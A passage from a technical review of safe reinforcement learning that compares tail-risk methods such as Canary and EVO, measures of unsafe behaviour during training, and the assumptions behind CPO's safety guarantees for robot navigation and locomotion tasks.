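Canary kept 82 of its 90 runs below the permitted 2 per cent, but it earned the least reward of the three on every task. On EcoAnt, it violated the limit a tenth as often as allowed and earned 60 per cent less than the counting version. On PointGoal, unconstrained PPO earned 69.

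The violation rates were low largely because Cantelli's inequality is loose. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended with Cantelli's condition still unmet, although most met the true 2 per cent requirement. Assuming a normal distribution instead would have been far too optimistic, putting the chance of a violation on EcoAnt at around one in a billion when the actual rate was about one in 500.

Canary also has worst-case bounds for each update, which contain the same factor of 1/(1−γ)² as CPO's. The experiments did not discount costs, so γ for costs was 1 and the bounds were infinite.

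### Modelling the largest costs

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the shape of the tail instead. Their algorithm, EVO, collects the costs that exceed the current average and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excess. Under this distribution, the chance that the excess is greater than x is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

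σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail fades. This is a standard model for extreme events because, for many distributions, the distribution of the excess over a threshold approaches this form as the threshold rises.

EVO picks a quantile of the fitted distribution and uses it as a safety margin in CPO's constraint:

current cost return + predicted change + margin ≤ d

Suppose σ is 5 and EVO uses the 90th percentile. With ξ = 0.5 the margin is 21.6, so under a limit of 25 the average cost can be at most 3.4. If the tail fades faster, with ξ close to zero, the margin is 11.5 and the average can be as high as 13.5.

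However, EVO raises the quantile during training while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below, until the margin reaches zero. An agent whose average cost stays below the limit for long enough therefore ends up with CPO's ordinary constraint. The policy with a rare cost of 100 has an average of 1, so EVO would gradually remove the margin meant to guard against it.

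Gao and colleagues prove that the average cost stays within the limit after an update if the margin is at least as large as CPO's possible overshoot. With their discount factor of 0.99 and δ of 0.01, the KL form of that overshoot is about 1,400ε_C. No policy would satisfy the constraint with a margin above 25, so this form of the guarantee requires an ε_C below about 0.018, and it covers only the average cost.

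Gao and colleagues trained EVO on eight robot tasks with six seeds and a cost limit of 25. EVO quickly brought the average cost below the limit and kept it there, with returns similar to CPO's. On PointGoal it earned less reward than CPO, which exceeded the limit. Training took about 4 per cent longer. When they replaced the fitted margin with a constant one, the agent still met its limit but earned less reward.

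The main results plot average cost, so they are evidence that EVO controls the average better than CPO, but not that it prevents extreme episodes. Gao and colleagues also divided each algorithm's return by the share of its episodes that violated the constraint, and EVO had the best ratio on seven of the eight tasks. This ratio does not measure how severe the violations were, and a high return can offset frequent violations.

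### When stricter limits fail

Limiting the tail of the cost distribution does not guarantee that the agent can find a useful policy. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs on navigation tasks with many hazards. One method gave the agent a running count of its remaining cost budget, and another predicted the distribution of future costs for every action. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal still had an average cost above about 130.

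Walking and running robots were easier to control. In three of four such tasks, an algorithm that penalised the highest predicted costs kept the worst tenth within the limit on every seed. Ordinary Lagrangian methods could also do this when Tetteh and Fleming lowered the limit on average cost, though they tried this with only one seed. A stricter limit on average cost may be enough for these robots.

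Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. On HalfCheetah, all of their algorithm's test episodes were safe and most had high returns. On PointButton, only 7 per cent of episodes were safe, though some of those had high returns. Canary fits this pattern on PointGoal, where it earned about 6 per cent of PPO's reward even with a limit four times as high.

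Another experiment varied the number of hazards on PointGoal. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the average cost of the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, that cost reached 397 and the return fell to 7. A run with two hazards did not fit the trend, and each setting had only one seed, so this is weak evidence that crowding causes the problem.

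### Unsafe behaviour during training

An average over training can also hide differences in how an agent learns. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a fraction of the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch and average these values over each third of training. They can also restrict the average to the worst batches.

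In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a circular unsafe area in episodes of up to 50 steps. CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average of the worst half of costs, were each unsafe in 11 per cent of all training steps. But in the last third of training, CPO scored 0.20 on the new measure and WCSAC scored 0.50, which correspond to runs of 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a full episode. CPO often touched the edge of the unsafe area, while WCSAC sometimes stayed inside it for a long time.

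CPO's score is the highest of ten episodes per batch and WCSAC's comes from only one, so the comparison should have favoured WCSAC. But there were only three seeds, and the ranking reversed after training, when CPO's average cost was 8.3, above the limit of 5, and WCSAC's was near zero. The best algorithm for safety during training can therefore differ from the best one for safety afterwards.

The measure can be misleading on its own. In the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest score in the last third, 0.19, because it took a short route across the unsafe area, but it did so in every test episode, at a cost of 9. Long violations also score worse than short ones, which is reasonable for overheating but not for a collision that lasts one step.

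Some theoretical guarantees for learning have a similar gap, because if one policy exceeds its limit by 10 and the next is 10 below, the violations add up to zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues call this error cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) and point out that it makes learning unsafe. They give a Lagrangian-type method and prove that its total excess, counted without cancellation, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average excess per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, although the total may still be large.

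### The assumptions behind CPO's guarantee

Achiam and colleagues' guarantee that an idealised agent stays within its cost limit throughout training holds only if the starting policy is within the limit. A new neural network may not meet this condition, and in Gao and colleagues' navigation tasks the initial policies were over the limit. Canary recovers by reducing first the mean cost and then the risk of a high cost, while EVO uses CPO's recovery step. Neither method guarantees that the agent is safe while it recovers.

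CPO's guarantee also depends on the cost signal capturing the harm. The tail methods depend on this too, because if breaking a vase is given no cost, it adds nothing to either the average cost or the cost of the worst episodes. Canary also needs a signal in which small costs are frequent enough to reveal the risk of large ones, and works well only when it has one.

The tail methods do change how much violation the designer has to tolerate. CPO allows any number of high-cost episodes if safe ones keep the average within the limit, while Canary aims to keep the share of high-cost episodes below a chosen level. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, 2024) aims for a stricter standard, a limit on the cost in each state that holds with high probability. This still allows some violations, and Zhao considers it intractable to guarantee the limit in every state with certainty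 when the agent has no model of its environment.
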